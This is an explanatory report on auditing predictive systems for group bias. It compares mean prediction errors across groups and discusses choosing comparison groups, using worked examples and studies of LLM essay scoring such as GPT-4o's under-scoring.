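# Group bias or general over-prediction: comparing average prediction errors in audits

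## Prediction errors, group averages and three meanings of bias

Comparing average prediction errors is a way to check whether a predictive system errs differently for one group of people than for another. A predictive system uses information about a person or case to estimate something, such as the mark a trained rater would give a spoken answer, what a patient will cost an insurer next year, or the probability that police will arrest a defendant again. The comparison works the same way for a large machine-learning model as for a short regression formula, because it uses only the predictions and the outcomes.

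### Audits and the data they need

An audit of a predictive system systematically checks its outputs against a standard, here that its errors should not fall differently on different groups. Some audits are run by a system's own developers. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), who all worked for the US test maker Educational Testing Service (ETS), checked an engine that scores spoken English. Outsiders run others. *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) cites journalists' work on car-insurance prices in minority neighbourhoods and an official investigation that found no proof of sex discrimination in the Apple Card, a credit card whose users had complained of lower limits for women. Who runs an audit affects how far to trust it, because a developer usually has the fullest data but also the most to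 lose from a bad result.

The data fit in a table with one row per case and columns for the prediction, the outcome and the group. RSMTool, an open-source package from ETS for evaluating scoring engines, has a fairness function that takes these three columns (system score, human score and group label) and an optional base group to compare the others with.

The cases should not be ones the developers used to fit the system. An ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term has a mean error of exactly zero over the cases used to fit it, however badly it predicts other cases, so an auditor who reused those cases could never detect overall over-prediction.

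Group membership is often hard to determine. ETS could use test-takers' self-reported native language. Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested forecasts of COVID-19 cases for US counties rather than individuals, so they grouped the counties by the White share of the population, a choice they admit is open to debate.

### Six people in two groups

Suppose a system predicts students' exam marks out of 100, and an auditor checks each prediction against the recorded outcome, which is the mark the student later received. Records can be flawed, but we assume here that the marks are accurate. The prediction error, which statisticians also call the residual, is the prediction minus the recorded outcome. It is positive when the system over-predicts and negative when it under-predicts.

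| Student | Group | Predicted mark | Recorded mark | Prediction error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 67 | 60 | +7 | 7 |
| 2 | A | 55 | 50 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 72 | 75 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 64 | 70 | −6 | 6 |
| 5 | B | 58 | 55 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | B | 49 | 55 | −6 | 6 |

A group's mean error is the average of its signed prediction errors, so over-predictions and under-predictions offset each other. For group A it is (7 + 5 − 3) / 3 = +3 marks, and for group B it is (−6 + 3 − 6) / 3 = −3 marks. On average, the system over-predicts for A and under-predicts for B, although it did the opposite for one student in each group. The error gap is the difference between the two means, which is 6 marks. The mean error over all six students is zero, so an auditor who computed only that figure would miss the gap.

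A quicker way to find a group's mean error is to subtract its average recorded mark from its average prediction. For Group B, subtracting 60 from 57 again gives −3. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* defines the bias of a forecast this way, as the mean of the forecasts minus the mean of the observations. An auditor who has only group averages can still work out each group's mean error, but not how widely the errors scatter around it.

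Yes/no outcomes must be coded as numbers before errors can be calculated. *RISE* (2026), which presents a visual tool for diagnosing unfairness in classifiers, codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then subtracts that from the predicted probability. A defendant with a predicted re-arrest risk of 0.3 then has an error of +0.3 if no arrest follows and −0.7 if one does. Neither error means much alone, since only a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 can give an error of zero, but the average across defendants is informative. If ten defendants each have a predicted risk of 0.3 and police re-arrest two of them, the errors sum to 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.0. The mean error is +0.1 because the system predicted three arrests among the ten and two occurred.

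Errors in money work like errors in marks. In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) studied the formulas that US health insurance markets use to pay insurers more for sicker members. In their example, people with mental health and substance use disorders cost $10,000 a year on average and the formula predicts $8,000, so the mean error is −$2,000. Health economists also express this shortfall as the ratio of predicted to actual spending, here 0.8, which makes groups with very different spending easier to compare. Gursoy and Kakadiaris used percentage errors for a similar reason, since counties differ enormously in population, but they caution that a percentage error becomes very large when the true value is small and is undefined when it is zero.

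### Which way to subtract

Published work uses both orders of subtraction, and readers who miss this will get results backwards. Loukina and colleagues subtract the human score from the system's score. Debelak (2026) also subtracts the actual value from the predicted one in *FairTree*, a method that searches a dataset for subgroups with unusual errors. But *Predictive Bias and Calibration* (2026), a set of university course notes, takes actual minus predicted, which is just as standard in statistics. One bank customer in the notes had a predicted default probability of 0.216 and did default. The notes list a residual of +1.907, which is actual minus predicted divided by the expected spread. Predicted minus actual, without that division, gives −0.784 for the same under-prediction.

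Zink and Rose use both orders of subtraction in a single paper. When they measure fairness, they take predicted minus actual, so a group for which insurers receive too little gets a negative number. They explain that they reverse the order when building new formulas because one of their methods adds a penalty that has to grow as the underpayment grows. In this report, a positive error always means over-prediction, and results from work that takes actual minus predicted appear with their signs switched.

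### Direction and accuracy

The last column of the table lists the errors without their signs. Averaging that column gives the mean absolute error, which is (7 + 5 + 3) / 3 = 5 marks for group A and (6 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 5 marks for group B. By this measure the system is equally accurate for both groups. But the signed mean errors were +3 for group A and −3 for group B. If a college admits students on predicted marks, group A has an advantage that the mean absolute error does not show.

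Weather forecasters have long reported mean error and mean absolute error side by side. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, works through ten daily temperature forecasts with errors ranging from −4 to +6 degrees Celsius. The mean error is 0.8 degrees, so the forecasts were slightly too warm on average. The mean absolute error is 2.8 degrees, so they were much less accurate than the mean error alone would suggest. The guide points out that even a bad set of forecasts can have a mean error of zero if the errors cancel out.

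Squaring the errors, instead of dropping their signs, combines direction and scatter in a way that simple algebra can separate. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. For the ten temperatures, the mean squared error is 10, of which 0.8² = 0.64 comes from the tendency to run warm and 9.36 from scatter. An audit that compared only squared errors between groups could report a difference without showing which component produced it.

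Debelak built *FairTree* around this distinction and illustrates it with automated essay scoring. A scoring engine might consistently mark down non-native speakers, or it might grade some of them accurately and others arbitrarily, without favoring high or low scores. Debelak counts both as fairness violations, which seems right, but they are different faults, and only the first shows up in a mean error.

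Real systems can be about equally accurate across groups but differ more in the direction of their errors. In Loukina and colleagues' speech-scoring data, which covered test-takers from six language backgrounds, native language accounted for 0.2% of the variation in the engine's squared errors and 1.7% of the variation in its signed errors. Both shares are small, but an auditor who checked only accuracy would have seen an effect less than an eighth as large.

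### When over-prediction hurts

Gursoy and Kakadiaris think absolute errors will rarely be the right choice in practice, because over- and under-prediction usually have different consequences. Which of the two is harmful depends on how the prediction is used. A defendant may stay in jail because a system overstates their re-arrest risk, while a student whose essay a system overrates gets a better grade than a human reader would have given. In Gursoy and Kakadiaris's example, a system sets credit-card limits, and the group with the positive mean error gets higher limits than it otherwise would.

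The health-payment case is less obvious, because the prediction goes to the insurer but the patient is the one harmed. When a formula under-predicts what a group will cost, the insurer loses money on each member of that group. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers respond by adjusting the drugs, services and providers they cover to make the plan unattractive to these people. An auditor therefore has to work out who acts on the prediction, and how, before deciding whether a positive or a negative mean error is unfavourable.

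Over-prediction can also be deliberate. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is so serious that forecasters may reasonably predict fog too often and accept the false alarms.

### What "bias" can mean

To a forecaster or a statistician, bias is a tendency to err in one direction. The airport forecasts have it, and so does any system whose mean error is not zero. In this sense, the word implies no criticism. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of search and recommendation systems, likewise uses "bias" for a fact about the system and "fairness" for the judgement of whether that fact is acceptable.

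Auditors often also use "bias" to mean a difference between groups in that tendency. A system can have either kind of bias without the other. One that over-predicts by 3 marks for everybody has statistical bias but no group bias in this sense. The system in the table has group bias, but its errors average zero over all six students, so it has no statistical bias.

In law, as in everyday speech, bias means discrimination, which is treating people wrongly because of their race, sex or some other protected characteristic or, on broader definitions, leaving them worse off without good reason. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) criticizes technical researchers for often treating bias and discrimination as equivalent, or measuring one without asking whether the other is present. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, also distinguishes where a bias is located, for instance in the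 data or in the algorithm, from who is morally or legally responsible for it.

The COVID-19 forecasts show how much these senses can differ. Gursoy and Kakadiaris examined weekly case forecasts for 2021 and split the counties into those with a larger non-Hispanic White share than the country as a whole and the rest. The main forecast, which combined several teams' models, had a mean error of −10% in the Whiter counties and −6% in the others. It under-predicted in both sets, which is statistical bias, and the gap of four percentage points between them is a group difference. The errors alone don't show whether the forecast discriminated. Gursoy and Kakadiaris observe that a forecast that is too low might bring a county fewer medical resources or might spare it some restrictions, and the errors don't show which happened. They are also no evidence that any forecaster meant to treat one set of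 counties worse.

Some scholars object to starting from errors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that defining bias as a gap between truth and output leaves out both the harm that errors do and the social conditions behind them. A mean error does leave these out, which is a reason to keep the statistical and moral senses of bias apart. Measuring errors is still useful, because someone who suspects harm from a scoring system will want to know which way it errs and for whom.

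The legal meaning of bias is unsettled, at least in the United States. American civil rights law has recognised both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for recipients of federal funds (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, Federal Register, 2025). The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

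In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still cover hiring software, and that the question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. An unintended difference in mean error between groups could therefore still serve as evidence in a dispute over a hiring tool, even though it would fall outside the Justice Department's revised rules for funding recipients.

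## Why a group's average error does not by itself show discrimination

Suppose an auditor checks a system that predicts re-arrest. The audit looks for bias against one group, defined by race or sex, say, which we can call the protected group. Its members' predicted risks turn out to be six percentage points too high on average. The auditor might then reason like this:

1. The system's mean error for the protected group is positive.
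2. An unbiased system would have a mean error of zero for that group.
3. So the system is biased against the group.

A group's mean error may be measured correctly and still not show discrimination. A mean error above zero is statistical bias, which means only that predictions for the group run high on average. A finding of discrimination requires group bias. For example, a system that predicts six points above everybody's actual risk has a mean error of +6 for every group, yet no group bias.

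The argument is also too broad, because applying it separately to the women and the men in that system's data shows a bias against both groups.

Auditors can easily make the assumption in line 2 without noticing. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) proposes checks for scoring engines. Its fairness checks call for comparable accuracy across subgroups and a mean signed error at or near zero, which it glosses as "no systematic bias". If an engine passes for every subgroup, the mean errors of any two subgroups cannot differ much. But a failure does not show whether the subgroups' errors differ, because an engine that is equally harsh to everyone also fails.

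### The error gap

The remedy is to measure the same error in a comparison group, whose mean error serves as the benchmark. If *m*₁ is the protected group's mean error and *m*₀ the comparison group's, the error gap, *g*, is:

*g* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

Rearranged, this splits the protected group's mean error into two parts:

*m*₁ = *m*₀ + *g*

Here *m*₀ is the part of the mean error that both groups share, and *g* is the part specific to the protected group. When both groups have a positive mean error, the shared part is general over-prediction.

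In the table below, police re-arrest 30% of the people in each group, and three systems predict their risk. Errors and gaps are in percentage points.

| System | Average prediction, protected group | Average prediction, comparison group | Mean error, protected group | Mean error, comparison group | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36% | 36% | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Y | 36% | 31% | +6 | +1 | +5 |
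| Z | 30% | 24% | 0 | −6 | +6 |

An auditor who looked only at the protected group would find the same average error, +6 points, for systems X and Y. But X over-predicts by the same amount for everyone, while Y over-predicts by five points more for the protected group than for others.

System Z would pass that auditor's test because its predictions for the protected group are right on average, but it has the largest gap of the three. A judge who ranked defendants by Z's predictions would tend to place members of the protected group above members of the comparison group, although police re-arrest both groups at the same rate. Testing the protected group alone can therefore miss a group difference or suggest one that doesn't exist.

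Splitting a group's average error into a shared part and a group part doesn't identify the cause of the error. For system Z, the shared part is −6 and the group part is +6, but one could equally describe Z as accurate in general and lenient to the comparison group. Swapping the two groups reverses the sign of the gap between their average errors but doesn't change its size. A gap can also arise because the groups contain different mixes of cases, or by chance.

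Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the gap either, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. If the developers of system Y subtracted two points from every prediction to correct for over-prediction, the mean errors would become +4 and −1, and the gap would still be 5.

### When testing one group is enough

In some data the faulty argument does no harm, because the shared error is tied to the group's error. The main case is a least-squares regression with a constant term, checked on the data used to fit it. Its errors sum to zero, because otherwise shifting the constant by the average error would give a better fit.

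Let *p* be the protected group's share of the cases, and let the comparison group be everyone else. An overall mean error of zero requires:

*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀ = 0

Solving for the comparison group's mean error gives *m*₀ = −*p m*₁ / (1 − *p*). Putting that into the definition of the gap gives:

*g* = *m*₁ + *p m*₁ / (1 − *p*) = *m*₁ / (1 − *p*)

If errors average zero overall, and the protected group makes up 20% of the cases and has a mean error of +4, everyone else must average −1, and the gap is 4 / 0.8 = 5. The errors for the six students in the earlier table also summed to zero. Group A made up half of the students and had a mean error of +3, so the gap was 3 / 0.5 = 6 marks.

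Since 1 − *p* lies between 0 and 1, the gap always has the same sign as the protected group's mean error, and one is zero exactly when the other is. The two tests therefore give the same result for whether there is a gap and for its direction, but not for its size. If the group makes up 2% of the data, its mean error is almost equal to the gap, but if it makes up half, its mean error is only half the gap.

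If the regression uses group membership as a predictor, least squares forces the mean error to zero in each group, so neither test can detect anything in the data used to fit the model.

On other data, the overall mean error, *m*, can take any value, and the same algebra gives a more general formula:

*g* = (*m*₁ − *m*) / (1 − *p*)

If the protected group makes up 20% of system Y's cases, the overall mean error is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the gap between the groups is (6 − 2) / 0.8 = 5. The formula is useful when an audit publishes only the overall figure and the protected group's figure. It also suggests a correction, which is to subtract the overall mean error from every prediction before testing the protected group. The adjusted errors then sum to zero, so the two tests agree again.

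### Where general error comes from

An overall error can appear as soon as a system is used on new cases. Suppose developers fit a risk formula when police were re-arresting 30% of defendants, and the rate later falls to 24% in every group because the police change their priorities. Statisticians call such a change drift. The formula still predicts 30% on average, so it now over-predicts by six points in every group. An auditor who tested only one group after the change would find this error and might attribute it to how the formula treats that group.

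Language models that score essays are an even clearer case. Developers fit a regression to past human scores, but a teacher can give a general-purpose language model a scoring guide and an essay and ask for a mark. Nothing in that procedure pulls the average mark towards the human average. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by US students on a scale of 1 to 6. The mean errors ran from −0.49 to +0.28 points, and 12 of the 18 models scored below the human raters on average. Two models from the same developer, DeepSeek, had mean errors of −0.04 and +0.28.

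The wording of the instructions also affects a model's average error. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three collections of essays, once with only brief labels for what to score and once with the full scoring guide. All 30 mean errors were negative, from −0.05 to −1.57. On one collection, the full guide brought the mean error of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from −0.39 almost to zero. On another, it made the same model harsher, moving its mean error from −0.66 to −0.83.

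That second collection, ELLIPSE, contains only essays by students learning English. An auditor who had only those essays would find that every model under-scored English learners, in some cases by more than a point on a five-point scale. By line 2 of the argument, this would count as bias against them. But the models under-scored the other two collections as well. Simply subtracting one collection's mean error from another's would not give a meaningful error gap either, because the tasks and scoring guides differ. A fair test would compare English learners with other students who did the same task and were scored under the same guide.

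Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a model's average offset from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. This is sensible for general error, but applying the same correction to every essay leaves any error gap between groups unchanged.

### From balanced residuals to audit software

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) studied how to fit linear regressions while controlling the influence of an attribute such as gender. One of their fairness criteria, balanced residuals, requires the average error to be the same in the protected group and in the rest of the data. That average doesn't have to be zero, so system X would satisfy the criterion.

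A criterion shows only whether a system meets it. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) proposed measuring how far a system departs from it by the difference between the two averages. This mean residual difference is the error gap with its sign reversed, because Žliobaitė subtracts the prediction from the outcome.

Žliobaitė gives two warnings, both about how far to trust the recorded outcomes. First, if those outcomes are the product of discrimination, a system that reproduces them perfectly has no errors and therefore no gap. Second, a system that treats everyone identically can have a large gap. For example, if it predicts a mark of 60 for every student, and the recorded average is 60 in the comparison group and 50 in the protected group, the gap is +10 marks. Žliobaitė counts this as a false alarm, on the assumption that discrimination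 explains the lower recorded marks. If the marks are accurate, the gap correctly shows that the system overrates the protected group.

Current audit software includes a standardised comparison of groups' average errors. SolasAI's Python function *solas_disparity.residual_standardized_mean_difference* subtracts a reference group's mean residual from the protected group's, then divides by the standard deviation of the residuals, a measure of how widely they scatter. Each residual is the outcome minus the prediction, so over-prediction for the protected group lowers the result. The function flags a difference only if it is statistically significant, exceeds a user-chosen threshold and runs in the unfavourable direction.

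Dividing a gap by the standard deviation of the errors lets an auditor compare gaps in marks, dollars and probabilities, but it can make a serious gap look small. For the six students, the standard deviation is about 5.2 marks, so their gap of 6 marks is about 1.15 standard deviations. Errors in predicting a yes/no event vary much more relative to the scale, because each outcome is either 0% or 100%. If all the predicted risks are near 30%, the standard deviation is about 46 percentage points, and system Y's gap of 5 points is only 0.11 standard deviations. An auditor using a threshold that suits exam marks could overlook a difference in risk scores that matters a great deal to defendants.

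### GPT-4o and 13,121 student essays

A well-known study of essay scoring shows how much the interpretation of a result can depend on the comparison used. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The model is now old, but researchers still cite the result, for instance in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). The figures below come from the study's June 2024 draft, as reported by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

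Johnson and Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. Trained raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide but was given no scored sample essays. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o had information about the writers' race.

GPT-4o's average score was 2.8 and the human average was 3.7, a mean error of −0.9. For Asian American students, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a mean error of −1.1. The mean error for white, Black and Hispanic students was about −0.9.

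GPT-4o under-scores Asian American students by an average of more than a point out of six, but it also under-scores white, Black and Hispanic students by nine-tenths of a point each. If the first figure alone showed bias against Asian American students, the others would show bias against the other groups too. With those three groups as the comparison, the shared part of the error is −0.9 and the error gap is about −0.2. (The article puts the extra deduction at a quarter of a point, presumably from unrounded figures.) Roughly four-fifths of the Asian American shortfall is therefore general under-scoring.

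Johnson and Zhang said they did not know what caused the remaining fifth of a point, and that this extra penalty was not terribly large but was too big to ignore. One possible cause is unrelated to race. GPT-4o's scores fell in a narrower range than the human raters' scores, especially at the top, where it gave only three essays a 6 and the raters gave 732. Asian American students had the highest human scores of any group, so this narrowing would lower their average score the most.

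A scoring formula that ignores race could produce the different average errors in the study. Suppose GPT-4o's score is, on average, one third of a point plus two thirds of the human score, whoever wrote the essay. An average human score of 3.7 then becomes 2.8, an error of 0.9 points, and 4.3 becomes 3.2, an error of 1.1 points. These averages match those in the study.

Squeezing of that strength is common in language models. In Rangel and Davalos's tests, essays that human raters scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays scored 1 got 2.15. The overall mean error can still be close to zero. Kimi-K2.6 squeezed its scores like the other models, but its mean error was −0.01. Such a scorer will tend to under-score any group of strong writers and over-score any group of weak ones, relative to the average.

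The straight-line version of this explanation fits the other groups less well. According to a reader's comment under the article, GPT-4o's average was 77% of the human average for white students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. With shortfalls of about 0.9, the human averages would be roughly 3.9 and 3.3. The formula above would then predict a shortfall of almost 1.0 for white students and less than 0.8 for the other two groups. Rounding could account for some of the mismatch. Squeezing could still be the cause if it mostly affects the very best essays, as the near-absence of 6s suggests.

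The averages alone can't distinguish a penalty on Asian American students from a penalty on good writing. That would require comparing their essays with other students' essays of the same quality.

The same comment gives another reason not to read too much into the gap. The ratio for Asian American students was 75%, so Black and Hispanic students fared worst when groups were compared by ratios instead of differences. The two measures can rank groups differently because a fixed number of points is a larger share of a low score than of a high one. An auditor should decide which measure matters before looking at the results.

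Other scoring engines have erred in the opposite direction, so an auditor can't assume the gap runs the same way in every system. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which ETS's older engine, e-rater, tended to score test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. A system that grew out of a 2021 coding competition did the same with Asian American students' answers on a reading test.

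### Later studies of group differences

A second test of GPT-4o found only small or negligible differences between the model's average and the human average in every group. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had it score about 5,200 essays from another US collection. This time the instructions included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received it. For Asian and Pacific Islander students, the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o still gave no 6s. The sample essays may have removed most of the harshness that Johnson and Zhang found, but the two tests also used different essays, so comparing them can't prove it.

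Burleigh and colleagues also tested each group on its own, checking whether its mean error differed from zero. The difference was significant for all but two groups. If significance alone proved bias, GPT-4o would have been biased against or in favour of nearly every group. The researchers instead judged bias by the size of the differences and called it minimal.

Their main analysis compared the model's scores between groups, without the human scores. Black students averaged well below Asian and Pacific Islander students, by 0.71 standard deviations. That is a gap in scores, and human raters had found one in the same direction. To turn a score gap into an error gap, one subtracts the human score gap from the machine's:

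(machine₁ − machine₀) − (human₁ − human₀) = (machine₁ − human₁) − (machine₀ − human₀)

The difference between two groups' average errors equals the gap between their average machine scores minus the gap between their average human scores. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these score gaps in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, a study of engines that score middle-school science answers. Engines trained on about 30,000 or about 1,000 English learners' answers did not distort the human score gap between English learners and other students. The researchers thought distortion was possible with about 200.

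Studies of general-purpose models have found more differences by language than by gender. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score essays on six topics from the collection that Johnson and Zhang used. First language significantly predicted the scoring error on five topics, and gender did on one. The direction of the language difference varied by topic, which is evidence against a fixed penalty on non-native speakers.

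Yang and colleagues separately asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's background, and they found larger language differences among the essays where it guessed correctly. The model may mark essays differently once it identifies the writer as a non-native speaker, or the essays with the most distinctive English may be both easier to identify and harder to score.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 541 essays by third and fourth graders. They found no significant overall difference in total scores between English learners and other students. But after they controlled for the human score, being an English learner explained an extra 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation, a small but statistically significant amount. An overall gap near zero can therefore hide differences between students of similar ability.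 Huang and Wilson also describe their overall measure as using absolute errors, so it would not show whether one group's scores were too high and the other's too low.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) summarises an experiment by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) that found both general over-prediction and a difference between groups. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on scored essays was more lenient than human raters to Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, and most lenient to German speakers. An auditor who tested only the Chinese speakers would have found over-prediction and might have reported favouritism towards them, even though they gained less than the German speakers.

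Gayed's own experiment covered 12,100 essays written by speakers of 11 languages for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model was Google's Gemma 3, trained further on 480 scored essays. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed could not compute exact errors and instead compared the model's scores within each band. Speakers of European languages scored higher than speakers of East Asian languages in all three bands, by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The number of training essays from each language did not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

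Gayed offers two explanations and thinks both may be true. The model may react to features of the writing that the scoring guide doesn't count. The European essays may also really be better within each band, since a band from 4 to 5 can include essays a full point apart.

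## Choosing the comparison group

The size of an error gap depends on which group the auditor uses for comparison. Suppose a system predicts the risk of re-arrest for three groups of defendants. Group A makes up 30% of the cases, B 50% and C 20%. The mean errors are +6 percentage points for A, +6 for B and +1 for C. An auditor wants to know whether the system is biased against A.

The auditor could compare A with everyone outside A, the largest group (B), the most favoured group (C, since over-prediction hurts defendants), or the whole population, including A. The table shows the result of each choice for A, and for B and C in case the auditor also tests them.

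| Benchmark | Gap for A | Gap for B | Gap for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside the group | +1.4 | +2.0 | −5.0 |
| Largest group (B) | 0 | n/a | −5.0 |
| Most favoured group (C) | +5.0 | +5.0 | n/a |
| Whole population | +1.0 | +1.0 | −4.0 |

Group A's gap can be anything from 0 to 5 points depending on the comparison group, and every figure is correct. The system's average error for A is the same as for B and worse than for C. The purpose of the audit determines which comparison matters.

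### The four candidates

Comparing a group with everyone outside it uses all the data and doesn't require the auditor to choose one group as the standard. It works well when the other groups have similar errors. In Johnson and Zhang's study of GPT-4o, white, Black and Hispanic students all had mean errors of about −0.9, so pooling them as a benchmark for Asian American students loses little information.

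Pooling the other groups is misleading when their mean errors differ. B and C together have a mean error of (0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.7 = 4.6, which describes neither group. If B and C swapped sizes, that figure would fall to 2.4 and A's gap would rise from 1.4 to 3.6, even though no group's mean error had changed. The benchmark also depends on which group is being tested. A and B have the same mean error, but B's gap is larger because C makes up a larger share of the people outside B than of those outside A. Auditors therefore shouldn't use these gaps to rank groups.

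The largest group is a practical choice because its average error is more reliable. In an audit of 1,000 defendants with predicted risks near 30%, chance would typically move the mean error of B, the largest group, by about 2 points in either direction and C's by about 3, and any chance error in the benchmark affects every gap measured against it. An auditor can also identify the largest group from a headcount, without looking at any errors. But the largest group is not necessarily treated well. Comparing A with B hides that the system over-predicts heavily for 80% of defendants and hardly at all for the rest. In some data, the largest group is also the protected group.

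"Most favoured" can mean the group that society has generally favoured, which the auditor names from outside knowledge, or the group that the system favours, which the auditor can identify only from the errors. Either can be a good choice if the worry is that some people are treated better than others. The drawback of the second is that the group with the best result in the data may have it partly by luck.

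The whole population is a convenient benchmark because audits usually publish an overall figure, and it is the same for every group, so A and B both get +1.0. But it includes the protected group, which is therefore partly compared with itself. Rearranging the earlier formula for the gap with everyone else, *g* = (*m*₁ − *m*) / (1 − *p*), shows how much this matters:

*m*₁ − *m* = (1 − *p*) *g*

Using the overall mean as the comparison multiplies the gap between the protected group and everyone else by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the protected group's share of the cases. For A, this gives 0.7 × 1.43 = 1.0. If men make up 90% of a prison's inmates, a 5-point gap between men and women shrinks to half a point when the auditor compares men with all inmates. Dividing by 1 − *p* recovers the gap with everyone else, but not the gap with any particular group.

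### Naming the group in advance

An auditor who sees the errors before choosing a benchmark can pick one that gives the result they want. The developer of the re-arrest system could compare A with B and report no gap, while a critic could compare A with C and report a gap of 5 points. Both calculations would be correct, and a reader shown only one could not tell that the other comparison existed.

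Choosing the comparison group after seeing the results can mislead even an auditor with no stake in them. Suppose a system over-predicts by 5 points for each of seven groups, and chance typically moves each group's measured mean error by 1 point. The highest and lowest measured errors will then differ by 2.7 points on average. An auditor who compares those two groups will usually find a gap, even though the system's true errors are equal.

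Auditors should write down the protected group, the comparison group and the reason for the choice before anyone calculates an error. The written plan should also cover where the group labels come from, how to treat people of mixed or unknown background, and what to do if a group turns out to be too small. Those details matter because an auditor can also change a result by merging or splitting categories. If the auditor of the re-arrest system merged B and C after seeing the errors, A's gap would shrink from 5 points against C alone to 1.4 points against the combined group.

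Instead of naming the comparison group, an auditor can set a rule in advance for selecting it, such as "the largest group" or "the group with the lowest mean error". Both rules prevent the auditor from picking the group at will, but only the largest-group rule avoids the seven-group problem, because the other selects whichever group has the lowest mean error by chance.

Circa, a software vendor, recommends that employers with more than two groups test every possible pair. This is reasonable for an internal search for problems. But seven groups make 21 pairs, and some will show large gaps by chance, so the auditor needs to correct for the number of comparisons.

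### Several protected groups, and combinations of them

When an audit covers several protected groups, comparing each with the same group makes the results easy to combine. If the gap against B is 0 for A and −5 for C, the gap between A and C is 0 − (−5) = 5. This subtraction doesn't work when each group is compared with everyone outside it, because the comparison group changes each time.

Testing race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects a combination of the two. Suppose four groups of equal size have mean errors of +6 for Black women, 0 for Black men, 0 for white women and +6 for white men. Black and white people both average +3, as do women and men, so the race gap and the sex gap are both zero. Yet the system's predictions for Black women are too high by 6 points on average, while those for white women and Black men have a mean error of zero.

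Choosing a benchmark for Black women is harder than choosing one for a group defined by a single characteristic. A comparison with white women isolates race among women, and a comparison with Black men isolates sex among Black people. In this example, a comparison with white men would give a gap of zero, even though they differ from Black women in both race and sex. It is safest to name the comparisons with white women and Black men in advance.

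Combined groups can be very small, which makes their averages unreliable both as results and as benchmarks.

### Does a fixed benchmark make one group the norm?

Audits in the United States often use white people or men as the benchmark. The official reviews of PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool, use white people. One objection is that this presents one group as normal and everyone else as a deviation from it. Another is that a report giving only gaps from the benchmark does not show the benchmark group's own errors or directly compare minority groups with each other.

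A defender of fixed benchmarks can reply that subtracting the benchmark group's error doesn't imply that the error is correct. In the example, B is over-predicted as much as A, and using B as the benchmark doesn't imply that +6 is the right error. There can also be a good reason to choose a particular benchmark. If auditors suspect that a system repeats a history of favouring white applicants, comparing other applicants with white applicants tests that suspicion directly.

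Publishing every group's mean error and size next to the gaps easily resolves the technical complaint, because readers can then try another benchmark. Using the whole population as the benchmark avoids naming a group, but the largest group still has the most influence on the average. Averaging the three groups' mean errors with equal weight gives (6 + 6 + 1) / 3 = 4.3, and A's gap becomes 1.7. However, a tiny group's unreliable average then counts as much as a huge group's.

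### What legal rules compare

The best-known legal rules also need a comparison group, but the American ones mostly compare selection rates, approval rates or scores rather than prediction errors. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who are selected. Calculating it requires no outcome data, which is useful in hiring because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

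Without outcomes, an auditor can't tell whether the predictions were right. Suppose a hiring tool predicts an average performance rating of 60 for both women and men, and selects half of each group, so the selection rates are equal. If the women would have averaged 66 and the men 60, the tool under-predicts women's ratings by 6 points on average and gets the men's average right. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this error.

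### The four-fifths rule

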